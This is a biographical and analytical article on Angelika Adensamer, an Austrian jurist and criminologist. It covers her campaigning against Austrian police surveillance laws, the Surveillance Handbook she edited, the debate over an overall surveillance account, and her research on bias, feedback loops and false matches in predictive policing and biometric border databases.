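# Angelika Adensamer: Austrian jurist, criminologist and digital-rights policy advisor

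## Training and career

Angelika Adensamer is an Austrian jurist and criminologist. She studies police surveillance in Austria, software that forecasts crime or flags suspects, and who is accountable for an official decision that a computer recommended. She worked on these subjects first as a policy advisor at epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights organisation, and from 2020 as a researcher at the Vienna Centre for Societal Security (VICESSE), a social science institute. Most of her main texts date from 2018 to 2022. The Austrian parliament widened police surveillance powers at the start of that period, and the European Commission proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence in 2021. Over those years, her focus shifted somewhat from what the police may collect to what officials do with computer recommendations.

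### Law and criminology

Adensamer received a law degree from the University of Vienna in 2014 and an MSc in Criminology and Criminal Justice from Oxford in 2016, according to VICESSE's staff page. The page lists her research interests as police, surveillance, protest law, AI regulation, and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies develop and affect society). She has also been on the editorial team of *juridikum*, an Austrian law journal with a critical, socio-legal focus, since 2013, according to the same page. In 2012 the journal published an essay by Andrea Kretschmann, which Adensamer later cited, on that year's amendment of the Security Police Act. The act sets out what the Austrian police may do to avert dangers.

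Soon after Oxford, Adensamer wrote her first publication on police law, a chapter with Maria Sagmeister on the Police State Protection Act. This 2016 statute covers police protection of the state against attacks on its constitutional order. Adensamer and Sagmeister criticised the tasks set out in the act as too broad and too vague. Their chapter appeared in 2017 in a Ministry of Justice series, in a volume from a week-long meeting of judges held in Carinthia the year before.

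In her later work, Adensamer combines law and criminology, examining both whether statutes permit police measures and how those measures affect crime and the people subject to them. In *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst* ("I know what you will have done next summer", 2019), she and the mathematician Lukas Daniel Klausner searched Austrian statutes for any rule that lets the police investigate without a suspicion, and reviewed the research on whether crime forecasts work. Klausner co-wrote most of her later academic papers.

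### Policy advisor at epicenter.works

epicenter.works began as AK Vorrat, short for a German name meaning "working group on retained data", and the old name points to its first cause: opposition to laws that made telephone and internet companies store everyone's connection data. Its range has since grown. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs' *Alumni Spotlight*, Adensamer listed net neutrality, freedom of assembly, EU data protection law, copyright upload filters and internet blocking among its topics, and described her own job as protecting citizens and their privacy "from government overreach".

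Much of the daily work at epicenter.works consists of writing formal comments on draft laws. When an Austrian ministry circulates a draft, outside bodies can submit a written opinion before parliament votes. In early 2019 the organisation submitted five long comments, according to its final report to the funding programme netidee, *HEAT 2.0 Evaluation der Anti-Terrorgesetze Österreichs* (October 2020). They dealt with social assistance, military law, a digital tax, records on pupils and students, and a bill on "diligence and responsibility" online, which the organisation regarded as a compulsory digital ID. Few of these are surveillance laws in the ordinary sense, but each touched on the organisation's field. The comments took up so much staff time that they delayed the handbook on surveillance law that Adensamer was leading, although the research for them went into the handbook and the first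 finished chapters helped with the comments.

Adensamer joined epicenter.works by early 2018 at the latest. The exact dates of her time there are unclear, because her biography at VICESSE omits the job. The earliest evidence of it is her Oxford post, which has no visible date. She wrote it a week after Austria's new government had agreed on its "security package", described that government as in office since December, and placed July 2017 in "last year", so the post dates from early 2018. She also wrote that "we" had campaigned against the first version of the package in 2017, but she may have meant the organisation before she joined it.

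By early December 2018 the organisation had finished its plan for the handbook, with ten people working under Adensamer's direction. At the end of that year, she and Lohninger gave a talk titled *Österreich* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany. They reported on Austrian digital policy after a year of the new coalition.

Adensamer probably left epicenter.works between April and October 2020, although neither epicenter.works nor VICESSE gives a day or a month. Two documents that epicenter.works wrote for netidee in October 2020 differ on whether she still worked there. The final report lists her as "Policy Advisor bei epicenter.works", while the shorter project summary describes her as the handbook's editor and a former policy advisor. The summary is probably right. The final report gives her title in a list of the handbook's authors, with a note that their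 individual contributions are set out in the book, which had gone to the printer in mid-April 2020. If someone copied the list from the book, her title was correct in spring but out of date by autumn. This would fit with VICESSE's statement that she became a researcher there in 2020.

### Researcher at VICESSE

Adensamer already had a connection to VICESSE through the handbook, as Reinhard Kreissl, the sociologist who founded the institute and headed it at the time, was one of the book's thirteen contributors. VICESSE describes itself as a private non-profit research organisation funded by project money from the European Commission and national funds. It studies security technology as a mixture of machines, people and organisations that change one another, and objects to treating such technology as a neutral tool for a fixed purpose. As a consultancy, it also carries out privacy impact assessments,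 which examine how a system that collects personal data will affect the people concerned, and advises police and security services on reorganisation. Adensamer thus moved from an organisation that campaigns against new police powers to one whose clients include the police. Her published views did not soften noticeably, and in 2021 she and Klausner still concluded that some policing tools are "better avoided altogether".

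*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) reviews automation in policing. A companion article, *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), looks beyond the police to organisations in general and examines how responsibility shifts within them once software starts to recommend decisions. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"; Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022) is a shortened and revised German version of the companion article.

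The Vienna Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees in the city, paid for this research through its Digitalisation Fund. The fund supported Adensamer and Klausner's project "Algorithms, Law and Society: Decision Makers Between Algorithmic Guidance and Personal Responsibility". The chamber also published the project's guidelines for employers and works councils, and worked with the researchers on VERA, a prototype web tool that accompanies the guidelines.

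The funder represents employees, so it has a stake in the papers' conclusions, which do favour employees. Adensamer and her co-authors argue that a caseworker cannot carry responsibility for a system that she can neither understand nor overrule. The funding is not a reason to discount this argument, which rests on published research that anyone can check, but it may help to explain why they chose to write about the staff who have to work with the software. By 2021 there was much less literature on these staff than on the people whom automated decisions affect, about whom a great deal had already been written.

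She left VICESSE at some point after 2020 and returned by October 2022, when the institute welcomed her back as one of three returning former members and assigned her to a project named POLIPA, among other work (*New Additions to the Team*, 2022). The institute did not give the reason for her absence or its length. Her staff page gives only "since 2020" and does not mention the interruption. The page is undated, so it cannot show that she still works there, and no dated record of a post after October 2022 has been found. VICESSE was reporting on new projects in January 2026 without mentioning her, but this is weak evidence that she has left because news items are not a staff list.

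| Date | Post or publication | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Joins the editorial team of *juridikum* | VICESSE |
| 2014 | Law degree, University of Vienna | VICESSE |
| 2016 | MSc in Criminology and Criminal Justice, Oxford | VICESSE |
| 2017 | Chapter on the Police State Protection Act, with Maria Sagmeister | Adensamer and Klausner |
| By early 2018 | Policy advisor at epicenter.works | Oxford Law Blogs |
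| 2019 | *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst*, on predictive policing in Austria | Adensamer and Klausner |
| 2020 | Leaves epicenter.works, probably between April and October | netidee; epicenter.works |
| 2020 | Researcher at VICESSE | VICESSE |
| August 2020 | *Handbuch Überwachung*, as editor | netidee; epicenter.works |
| 2021 | *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* | Adensamer and Klausner |
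| 2021 | *Computer Says No* | Adensamer and colleagues |
| 2021 | *Algorithmen in der Entscheidungsfindung*, guidelines for the Chamber of Labour, with Klausner | Adensamer and colleagues |
| 2022 | *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* | Adensamer and colleagues |
| October 2022 | Returns to VICESSE after an interruption | VICESSE |

### Decision support, profiling and proportionality

Three terms recur throughout these texts, and each has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech.

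Algorithmic decision support (ADS) is software that scores, sorts or recommends while a human formally makes the decision. For example, a program at a welfare office marks an application as probable fraud, and a caseworker reads the mark and signs the refusal. If the program sent out the refusal on its own, stricter legal rules would apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions of this weight. A separate EU directive on police data requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention. It therefore matters a good deal whether the caseworker really decides or only signs. Adensamer and colleagues question the word "support", putting it in quotation marks in one of their headings, because staff often have to accept or reject a suggestion without the training or documents needed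 to judge it, and in less time per case than before. They found such systems in hiring, welfare, credit, policing and criminal sentencing.

Profiling, in the legal sense, is the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Adensamer and Klausner rely on a similar definition in the police directive. Both the processing and the purpose are required. A program that forecasts burglaries street by street from building types and past break-ins is decision support because it can guide police patrols, but it does not profile anyone if it uses no data about identifiable people.

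Under a 2018 Austrian law, the police receive the booking data of air passengers. They may compare the names with wanted lists to find people they are already looking for. They may also run all the records against a set of criteria to see which travellers fit. This second procedure is clearly profiling, because it assesses people about whom the police knew nothing. The legal term is different from "racial profiling", the practice of stopping people because of how they look. Racial profiling does not require a computer, but software trained on records of such stops can reproduce the same bias.

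Courts apply a proportionality test when the state interferes with a fundamental right such as privacy. Adensamer and Klausner explain that authorities interfere with the rights to privacy and data protection whenever they process data about people, and that this interference becomes a violation if the measure is disproportionate. The measure also needs a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the state will use it. The court then asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the gain.

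A hypothetical case shows how the steps differ. A police force wants to fingerprint everyone who enters a football stadium to catch pickpockets. The aim is legitimate, and the measure might be suitable, since a print on a stolen wallet could identify the thief. It would probably fail on necessity, because plain-clothes officers at the gates could do much the same with far less intrusion. If nothing milder worked, a court would still have to weigh the intrusion on forty thousand spectators against the benefit of solving a few dozen thefts. Most disputes about surveillance concern these last two steps, since hardly anyone denies that the police should catch criminals or that more data will sometimes help them.

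A court applying the test normally examines only the measure that a complainant has brought before it. This limitation matters a great deal for Adensamer's work at epicenter.works. Ten powers may each pass the test even though no court has ever assessed the combined surveillance of a person subject to all ten. The handbook project started from this problem. The plan was to begin with the individual, count the surveillance measures that already apply to her, and examine how the authorities could combine the data.

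## The campaign against Austrian surveillance laws and the surveillance handbook

In 2018 the Austrian parliament passed a set of laws that considerably expanded surveillance powers. The government called it a "security package", and its opponents called it the surveillance package. A first version had failed before the election of October 2017, after heavy criticism from experts, academics and civil society. The far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) had opposed that version, and its spokesman Herbert Kickl had said it would mean "the end of the rule of law as we know it". By early 2018 the FPÖ was governing with the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), and Kickl was interior minister. Adensamer pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs that he was now proposing the same package with minor amendments.

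### The measures in the package

The most controversial measure was state spyware, which Austrians call the *Bundestrojaner* ("federal Trojan"). Services such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so anyone who intercepts it on the way gets only unreadable data. The police therefore wanted to install a program on the phone to read messages before encryption or after decryption.

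A second measure was data retention on suspicion, also known as "quick freeze". Telephone companies normally keep traffic and location data, which show who called whom and from where, until the customer has paid the bill. The package lets the authorities order a company to keep such data for up to a year. An EU directive of 2006 had gone further by requiring companies to store everyone's data for six months, but the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014. Adensamer called the Austrian measure a kind of "data retention light".

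Since September 2019, anyone who buys a SIM card or credit for one has had to register their identity. Adensamer stressed that companies now had to collect buyers' details as well as store them.

The package also let the police use live footage from private cameras and required operators to store recordings and hand them over. Cameras could read the number plates of passing cars, and the police could keep the data for two weeks without a court's approval. Other provisions extended the use of IMSI catchers, which locate mobile phones, and made it easier for the police to open private letters.

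### Adensamer's objections

The police argued that if they may intercept a text message, they should be allowed to read the same message when it is encrypted. Adensamer replied in her Oxford post that hacking a device is far more intrusive than intercepting a message, and that it endangers other people's computers too. Spyware gets into a phone through a flaw in the operating system. Police who want to keep using the flaw have an interest in the manufacturer not finding out about it, which leaves everyone else with the same system exposed. Her example was WannaCry, a program that locked the files of 200,000 victims in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. The example is only partly convincing, because Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak and many victims had not installed it.

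Adensamer also objected that authorities who buy knowledge of unpatched flaws to install spyware put money into a legally grey market, where they may be bidding against criminals. She argued that evidence gathered this way is open to doubt, since anyone else who knows the flaw could have planted files on the suspect's phone, and it was unclear how a court would find out. She added that crime in Austria had been falling for years and only internet crime was rising, so the state would be weakening computer security in the one area where crime was growing. The overall fall in crime is a weaker argument against a measure aimed at terrorism, where cases are rare but a single one can be very serious.

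At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2018, Lohninger and Adensamer described the package as completely excessive and discussed it alongside the government's treatment of the GDPR. They argued that the coalition was trying to undermine the regulation by excluding data subjects' rights, creating wide exemptions and avoiding penalties where it could. People would thus have fewer ways to find out how their data was used or to object, while the police gained access to more of it.

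In September 2019 Adensamer spoke on surveillance in public space at a Chamber of Labour conference in Vienna. Her slides, *Privatsphäre im öffentlichen Raum* (2019), include a reply to the claim that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. She argued that the state has to justify interfering with fundamental rights, and that people don't have to justify using them. This is legally sound and is the starting point of the proportionality test, but it doesn't explain how surveillance harms law-abiding people. For that she turned to the "chilling effect", citing a text by Schauer. When people are unsure what might count against them, cautious ones also give up legal activities, such as going to a demonstration that the police are filming. She gave no figures for how often this happens in Austria.

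### The case for an overall surveillance account

The idea of an overall surveillance account came from Germany. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the German rules on data retention, though it held that retention could be lawful in principle. It added that the legislature must show greater restraint in imposing new storage duties, given all the data collections that already exist. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, recounts how the jurist Alexander Roßnagel turned this remark into a double proportionality test. The legislature would first examine a new measure on its own, then the total burden that all state surveillance places on civil liberties. Roßnagel also named the idea.

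The second test can fail even if every measure has passed the first. One reason is that the police can combine the data from several measures. Another is that the benefits may overlap. If two powers mostly help to catch the same offenders, the second power adds little security but still intrudes further.

Adensamer made her own case in late 2019, in an article for the journal of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. Much of it is about how a single surveillance power can become more intrusive over the years without any change in the law, rather than how powers add up. She gave three reasons for this.

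In 2019 the Austrian police were testing 76 drones and planned to introduce face recognition that December, both without a new legal basis. The face recognition software would compare stills from video footage with a police database of between one and five million records. Officials defend the existing rules as "technology-neutral". Adensamer found the term misleading, because a drone can film into a private flat and is much harder to avoid than a camera on a pole. She argued that if a power becomes more intrusive, the old proportionality test no longer holds, and parliament may have to restrict or abolish the power. She made the same point about crime forecasting.

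Her second reason was the size of the databases. Even with an accurate system, the more people the police check for something very rare, as they do with air passengers, the more innocent people they will flag.

The third was data storage by private companies. The Austrian police may demand basic customer data from telephone companies without further conditions, so they can obtain more when companies store more. Adensamer mentioned a draft digital tax that critics had attacked because companies would have had to keep browsing histories to calculate it. The police could then have obtained these histories without any change to police law. She concluded that critics who read only police bills will miss part of the expansion.

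In a hypothetical example of how the powers could combine, a woman lives outside Vienna in late 2019 and all the measures in the package are in force.

- On her way to work a camera reads her number plate, and the police keep the record for two weeks.
- She changes to a train at a station whose operator has to hand over its video recordings on request.
- Her phone connects to one mast after another all day. Her provider would normally delete the location data after billing, but an order from the authorities can preserve them for a year. Because she had to register her SIM card, the data lead directly to her name.
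- In the evening she joins a demonstration, and a police drone films the crowd. Software can compare her face with the police database, although it will find her only if she is already in it.

Each measure has a plausible purpose, such as finding a wanted car or investigating an assault. Anyone who combined the records would learn where she works, whom she calls and what she demonstrates for. The example shows what the police could collect. They would collect much less about most people, because they would have no reason to request their records.

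A single serious investigation can involve many surveillance measures. Poscher and Kilchling, in *Entwicklung eines periodischen Überwachungsbarometers für Deutschland* (March 2021), cite an evaluation of the powers of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The evaluation found several cases with more than 50 covert measures each, and one with 426.

### The Handbuch Überwachung

The *Handbuch Überwachung* ("Surveillance Handbook"), which Adensamer edited, came out in August 2020. It grew out of a 2016 handbook by the same organisation on evaluating anti-terror laws. The new edition was meant to help journalists, students, officials, politicians and interested citizens follow often highly technical debates, and to supply material for an overall account. According to the final report to netidee, it was a first step towards designing such an account.

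The thirteen contributors' chapters fall into four groups. The first deals with surveillance and society, including a short history of Austrian police powers. The second explains the powers in detail, from undercover investigation to telephone interception. The third and fourth, which are shorter, cover the rights of the people affected and the evaluation of laws. The fourth ends with a checklist for assessing a measure. To find out how often the police use their powers, the team relied on ministers' answers to parliamentary questions and sent its own requests to the authorities.

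The team had planned a handbook of 120 pages and ended up with 214. It printed 150 copies, which had run out by October 2020, and put the whole text online under a free licence. Copies went to people who make and review surveillance law, including the ministers of justice and the interior, the president of the Constitutional Court and politicians from several parties, among them Kickl. This does not show that they used the handbook.

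Boedicker (2020) reviewed the handbook for FIfF's journal in *Angelika Adensamer (Hrsg.): „Handbuch Überwachung“*. She found its explanations of surveillance technology thorough and easy to follow. She singled out the checklist, saying that it lacked nothing and that she thought it would work equally well for German bills. Her reservations were small. She wanted more glossary entries and an index in the printed edition, and she found the list of legal sources useful only for Austria. Boedicker was a sympathetic reviewer who had put together the 2019 issue on the overall account in which Adensamer's article appeared.

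### Can anyone draw up such an account?

That issue also contained two strong attacks on the idea. Felix Bieker and Benjamin Bremert, who worked at a German data protection authority and had already criticised the account in 2018 with Thilo Hagendorff, doubted that anyone could carry it out. The EU, the federal state, the regions and sometimes municipalities make surveillance rules, and the police apply them differently from place to place. It is also unclear how to weigh a phone tap against a camera, or whether parliament should repeal the newest law or the oldest if the total exceeds the limit.

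Bieker and Bremert's main concern was the political effect of a court setting a limit on future surveillance laws. Such a ruling would also imply that all existing measures are acceptable, although nobody had asked the court to judge them as a whole. They preferred a data protection impact assessment for every surveillance bill, which would examine how the bill interacts with existing measures before parliament votes.

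Pohle thought this would solve none of the problems they had raised. He also objected that no proposal for an account covers surveillance in welfare, health, schools or immigration offices, except where the police or intelligence services can reach the data. He argued that an account of everything would be impossible, that any selection would be arbitrary, and that a government that wants a new power has every reason to make the existing total look small. He described the organisation's 2016 handbook as almost too detailed in some respects and full of gaps in others, and noted that its method assessed only individual bills and left the full account for later.

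Pohle instead proposes an inventory of remaining freedoms. Parliament would have to name the freedoms that people can still exercise without being watched or expecting to be, and give reasons. This shifts the burden of proof, because a critic could challenge the inventory with a single measure that reaches into a supposedly free space, rather than having to add up dozens of measures as with an overall account. Pohle concedes that people disagree about freedom as much as they do about surveillance, so the problem of definition remains.

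Roßnagel responded to the practical doubts by calling first for central statistics on every use of surveillance powers and a check on the outcome of each case. He did so in an expert opinion for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, which Frank Herrmann quotes in the same issue of FIfF's journal. Such figures would be useful even without agreement on a limit. Adensamer's version does not depend on a fixed limit either. She asked for regular reviews, and for parliament to cut back powers that turn out to be excessive.

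Poscher and Kilchling tried to make the idea measurable. They too doubted that lawyers could define an absolute limit, so they proposed a "surveillance barometer" to compare levels of surveillance between periods and places. It would combine the number of times the authorities access data with a weight for how intrusive each kind of access is. Locating a missing person's phone in a forest, for example, should not count the same as searching bank records for money laundering. They cited Adensamer's article and the handbook when discussing how new technology changes old powers, but wrote that nobody had yet proposed a way to put an overall account into practice.

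Comparison over time deals well with the missing limit but doesn't solve the problem of selection. The pilot concentrated on data that companies and authorities store about everyone and left out video surveillance except where the authorities access stored recordings. That would exclude much of what Adensamer had described at the Chamber of Labour. The researchers also expected the public statistics to be too patchy to give a realistic picture, which supports Roßnagel's view of where to begin.

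### The Constitutional Court's ruling of 2019

On 11 December 2019 the Austrian Constitutional Court (VfGH) struck down parts of the package after a challenge by members of parliament from the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS (VfGH's *Kfz-Kennzeichenerfassung und „Bundestrojaner“ verfassungswidrig* (2019)). The court annulled the provisions allowing covert recording of number plates, police use of data from average-speed cameras, and spyware. It rejected the rest of the applications, according to the summary on gesetzefinden.at (2019). It did not annul the provisions on SIM registration or data retention on suspicion.

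According to an English summary by the VfGH (2019), the court accepted that number-plate recognition and the surveillance of encrypted messages may be suitable for fighting crime and terrorism. But the headnote on JUSLINE, a legal database, describes an interference that also affects uninvolved people and is disproportionate to the offences that allow it. On spyware, the court found that the law provided no effective and independent supervision during the surveillance. It also found that the law violated the protection of the home, because the police did not have to tell people afterwards that they had installed the program.

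epicenter.works had campaigned for years mainly on the security risk, and in an article for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, it credited the campaign with making most people understand that risk. The reasons in the headnote are different ones. This mattered later, because a legislature can add supervision and notification to a spyware law, while it cannot remove the need for an open flaw in the phone. The court also assessed the measures one by one and drew up no overall account.

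### The messenger law of 2025

In July 2025 parliament passed a new law on messenger surveillance. Only two members of the governing parties objected, as heise online reported in *Austria*. The SPÖ was now in government, and the FPÖ again opposed the spyware.

The government argues that criminals and terrorists have moved to encrypted services that the authorities cannot monitor. An article in the interior ministry's magazine (BMI) sets out the limits of the new power. Only the state security service may use it, and only to prevent attacks on the constitutional order that carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years, when all other means are hopeless. Three judges of the Federal Administrative Court must approve each case, for at most three months, although a single judge can do so in an emergency. The ministry's legal protection commissioner may inspect all the messages at any time and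 order their deletion. In principle, the person concerned must be told afterwards and can then complain. If the service uses the spyware more than 30 times in a year, the minister must report to a parliamentary committee.

These rules respond to the defects that the court had found in 2019, and the power is much narrower than a general tool for criminal investigations. Fifty organisations from 16 countries nevertheless objected to the law in epicenter.works' *Offener Brief gegen den Bundestrojaner* (2025). They argued that the commissioner is organisationally part of the ministry that uses the spyware, and that the intelligence service vets the people who supervise it. They also called the law a legal fiction, because no software can read only messages without gaining full access to the phone. The letter also makes the objection about open flaws that Adensamer had raised in 2018. She had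 long since left the organisation and is not among the signatories.

The FPÖ and the Greens took the law to the Constitutional Court. Christian Hafenecker of the FPÖ accused the government of deliberately keeping security holes open, according to heise online's *State malware comes before the Constitutional Court of Austria*. In a January 2026 parliamentary debate, one speaker conceded that the law might not be mass surveillance but called it mass endangerment, regardless of its safeguards (Nationalrat, 2026).

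Auer (2026), in *Grün-Blau gegen Messenger-Überwachung*, called the case a déjà vu. At the public hearing on 22 June, the applicants' lawyer, Michael Rohregger, accepted the aim of the law but argued that little of substance had changed since 2019. Sylvia Mayer, the head of the state security service, replied that people now communicate almost entirely through messengers and that workable software exists. Kurier reported in *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026) that the judges did not always seem satisfied with the government's answers.

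While the case was pending, the ÖVP also called for electronic ankle tags for people whom the authorities consider dangerous. In *Nach der Messenger-Überwachung ist die Fußfessel für Gefährder der konsequente nächste Schritt* (2026), its parliamentary leader described the tags as the logical next step after messenger surveillance. The same person could well be tagged and have their phone monitored, so this is the kind of proposal for which Adensamer and her colleagues wanted an overall account.

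The court put the messenger law on the agenda for its autumn session (VfGH's *Vorschau Oktober 2026* (2026)). In November state secretary Jörg Leichtfried said the government was buying the software, which he did not name, and expected it to be ready by the end of March 2027. The Greens, in *Zadić/Zorba* (2026), demanded that the purchase stop until the court had ruled, and complained that the government had yet to deliver the tougher penalties for misuse it had promised. The court had still not ruled on 14 November, according to AusztriaHirek.hu's *Messenger-Überwachung ab Frühjahr 2027 geplant* (2026).

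## Automation in policing

The court challenges to the surveillance package were about which data the police may collect. In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), Adensamer and Klausner examine what happens when software analyses the data. The article reviews other people's research and adds a legal analysis. It covers crime forecasts, scores for the risk of reoffending, face recognition, fingerprint matching and the screening of air passengers.

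Its forerunner was a 2019 article by Adensamer and Klausner on predictive policing in Austria. Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Austria's Federal Criminal Police Office had worked on forecasting models since 2007, according to a minister's answer in parliament, or since 2004, according to the head of its spatial analysis unit. One system produced weekly forecasts for certain types of crime. Another, CriPA, was meant to map likely burglaries in Vienna from 2015, but the police did not adopt it. For 2019, the office planned a method that rates places by their surroundings, such as nearby parks and bars, old buildings and average income. Adensamer and Klausner found that most of these systems used no personal data and therefore did not interfere with privacy rights. They still advised against using the systems because they doubted both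 the data and the forecasts.

### Police data and models

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. Victims of sexual and racist offences often don't go to the police, and officers who stop members of minorities more often also record more offences among them. Software trained on these records will reproduce both distortions unless someone corrects for them.

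Even accurate records can mislead. The area around a railway station has many thefts per resident, because few people live there and many pass through. If analysts divide the thefts by the number of people present instead, the rate may be ordinary. Physical evidence can also mislead. Cotton swabs contaminated with the DNA of a worker at the factory that made them once led German police to link at least 40 crime scenes, from burglaries to murders, to an unknown woman they called the "Phantom of Heilbronn".

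The next problem is the choice of model. Oakland, California, tried out an algorithm modelled on the study of earthquakes, on the theory that one crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does aftershocks. Its central calculation was little more than a moving average of recent crime. It left out how policing changes crime and how some groups react to policing more strongly than others. If the police watch one group more closely and another less, the first group, which has few other ways to get money, might commit 10 fewer offences, while the second notices that it is watched less and commits 30 more. Crime would then rise by 20, even if the forecast for the first group was correct.

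Adensamer and Klausner dispute the claim, made by supporters of these tools, that sophisticated software at least makes better decisions than people. They cite a study of COMPAS, a program that several US states use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Its predictions were no fairer or more accurate than those of people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. This result is a serious problem for an expensive product, but it doesn't show how COMPAS compares with experienced judges.

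### Feedback loops and evaluation

A forecast can produce the data that seem to confirm it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have recorded more of it in one. If they follow the software's forecast and send more patrols there, the patrols find more dealing because they are looking for it, and the next forecast rates the district as even more dangerous.

Adensamer and Klausner describe this loop for policing in general, but it should be much weaker for burglary, because victims mostly report it whether or not a patrol is nearby. The Austrian systems dealt largely with burglary, so the objection applies less to them than to software that forecasts offences the police discover on their own.

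Burglary forecasts are just as hard to evaluate. If the software predicts a break-in and none happens after the police send a patrol, the patrol may have deterred the burglar or the forecast may have been wrong. The police also have conflicting interests, since they want to prevent the crime but need it to happen to prove that the forecast was right. A large literature review that Adensamer and Klausner cite found little empirical evidence for either the promised benefits or the feared harms. In 2019 they concluded that researchers must find new methods of evaluation or question the whole idea.

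The police could partly solve this problem by producing forecasts for every district but acting on only a randomly chosen half of them. The other half would show how often the forecasts come true when nobody intervenes, and comparing the two halves would show whether the patrols help. It would still be hard to tell whether burglars had moved to the next district, a displacement effect that the 2019 article also mentions.

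Results also depend on conditions that have little to do with the algorithm. In a study of police use of face recognition in London and South Wales, camera position, the quality of the watchlist photos, and officers' expectations and boredom all affected the results. A vendor's laboratory test is therefore weak evidence of how well a system works on the street.

### Retail bias and wholesale bias

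Adensamer and Klausner call the bias of one human decision-maker "retail bias" and the bias of a system applied to everyone "wholesale bias". They knew of no one who had drawn the distinction in these terms before. Their example is a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. She handles 12 cases a day on 250 working days a year, so about 3,000 people a year are subject to her bias. If an organisation has 30 offices with ten caseworkers each, and all 300 have to use software with the same bias, up to 900,000 people a year are subject to it. People who have heard about the caseworker's bias might manage to see one of her colleagues instead, but they cannot avoid the software that way.

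These figures compare one caseworker with a whole organisation. Without software, the 300 caseworkers would still decide 900,000 cases a year, each with her own biases. The software's main effect is to make those biases identical. When caseworkers have different prejudices, some of the effects cancel out, and a person one caseworker turns down may do better with another. A shared system disadvantages the same people every time. This matters less if the staff already share a prejudice. If most officers in a city are quicker to stop young Black men, a young Black man cannot avoid that bias by meeting a different officer.

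A shared system is also easier to audit and correct than 300 people. An auditor can run thousands of invented cases that differ only in the eyebrows, measure the effect, and have the fault removed for everyone at once. Training 300 caseworkers out of an unconscious preference would take far longer and might not work. But the auditor needs access to the system, and the organisation has to act on what she finds. A fault may also be hard to repair. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled some Black people as gorillas, and three years later the company had apparently only blocked the label. Wholesale bias is a stronger argument against systems that outsiders cannot test than against automation in general.

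### False matches in large databases

The base rate fallacy means overrating a match or alarm by ignoring how rare true cases are among all those checked. Suppose that 10 out of a million air passengers are planning a serious crime. Software flags 9 of them, but also 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged passengers is planning a serious crime, even though the software sounds very accurate.

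The EU-wide screening of air passengers' booking data, or Passenger Name Records (PNR), is an example of the problem. Austria alone had recorded almost 24 million entries by 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), human review found that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. This is a share of the people flagged, not of all passengers.

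Adensamer and Klausner give the example of a system that wrongly matches 0.1% of the fingerprints it compares. It would produce about 1,000 false matches in a database of a million people and 295,000 in one of 295 million, the number of people the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) was projected to affect in 2025. The EES records the border crossings of non-EU nationals on short stays and stores their fingerprints and facial images.

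The calculation holds when the police search the whole database for one print, but not when a border guard checks a traveller's fingers against the single record under her name. The size of the database then makes no difference, and a rate of 0.1% means that one impostor in a thousand would pass as her. The risk for an honest traveller is that the system fails to recognise her fingers.

For searches of a whole database, engineers usually limit the errors per search and not per comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) lays down the specifications for the EES, and Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system* lists the limits:

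| Type of check | Permitted false matches | Permitted failures to recognise the right person |
|---|---|---|
| One traveller against one record | 0.05% | 0.5% for fingerprints, 1% for faces |
| One traveller against the whole database | 0.1% of searches | 1.5% for fingerprints, 1% for fingerprints and face together |

At the EU's limit for searches, a million searches for people who are not in the database would produce about 1,000 false hits in total. In Adensamer and Klausner's example, a single search produces 295,000. To meet the limit with 295 million records, a system could make only about three false matches per trillion comparisons. They acknowledge this briefly, calling the necessary thresholds "almost unattainably stringent". Their example therefore shows why a large database needs a far stricter system, but it does not show how many false matches the EES produces.

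The limits are requirements, so they don't show how often the EES is wrong at the border. Only accuracy measurements could show that, and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, has to take them at least once a month.

The system is also smaller than projected. It started in October 2025 and had registered more than 160 million entries and exits by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026). Many travellers will be counted at least twice. Not every crossing adds fingerprints, either. Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities had to switch the system off when too many passengers arrived. Airports officially lost the option of pausing the checks in September, according to Pasola's *Entry/Exit System update*, but that month EU officials informally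 let nine countries delay the full biometric checks, according to Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026).

Adensamer and Klausner correctly expected authorities to connect separate databases, which they warned would make false matches more likely. In May 2025 the European Commission set the starting date for a shared Biometric Matching Service, which lets authorities search the fingerprints and faces in several EU systems together.

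### Limits on open-ended data mining

In their 2019 search of Austrian statutes, Adensamer and Klausner found that the police almost always need a concrete reason to investigate someone. The Code of Criminal Procedure requires specific facts that point to an offence. The Security Police Act and the Police State Protection Act let the police act earlier, but only in response to a particular situation or group. The one exception was the PNR Act of 2018, under which the police screen every passenger. Adensamer and Klausner described this as new to Austrian law and concluded that the EU directive behind it was illegal.

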